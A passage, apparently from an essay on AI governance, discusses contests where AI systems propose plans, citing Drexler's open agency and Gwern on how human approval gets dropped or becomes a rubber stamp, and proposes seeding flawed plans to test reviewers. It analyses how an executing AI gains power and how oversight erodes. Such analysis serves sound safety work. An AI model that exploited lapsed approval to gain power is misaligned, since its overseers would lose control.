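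Whoever carries out the winning plan has the most immediate power. If the system that proposed the plan also executes it, winning gives it money, access and time to act, and the contest merely decides which agent to put in charge. Separating proposal from execution, as Drexler's open agency does, avoids this, provided the sponsor keeps the right to stop the work.

As contests get faster, the pressure to drop human approval will grow. Gwern points out that once machines have sped up every other step, the human step limits how fast the whole process can go. If a contest takes a week and approval takes a day, dropping approval saves only an eighth of the time. If the contest takes an hour, dropping approval makes the whole process 25 times as fast. Drexler is probably right that few strategic decisions need to be made within the hour, but routine decisions are far more common, and approving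 many of them can amount to setting a strategy.

People can also give up their authority without anyone formally taking it. Gwern's example is Google Maps, which only recommends routes but reshapes a city's traffic because so many drivers follow them. Similarly, a council that has approved the last two hundred winning plans may have stopped reading them. One test would be to slip in an occasional plan with a known, serious flaw and see whether the council rejects it.
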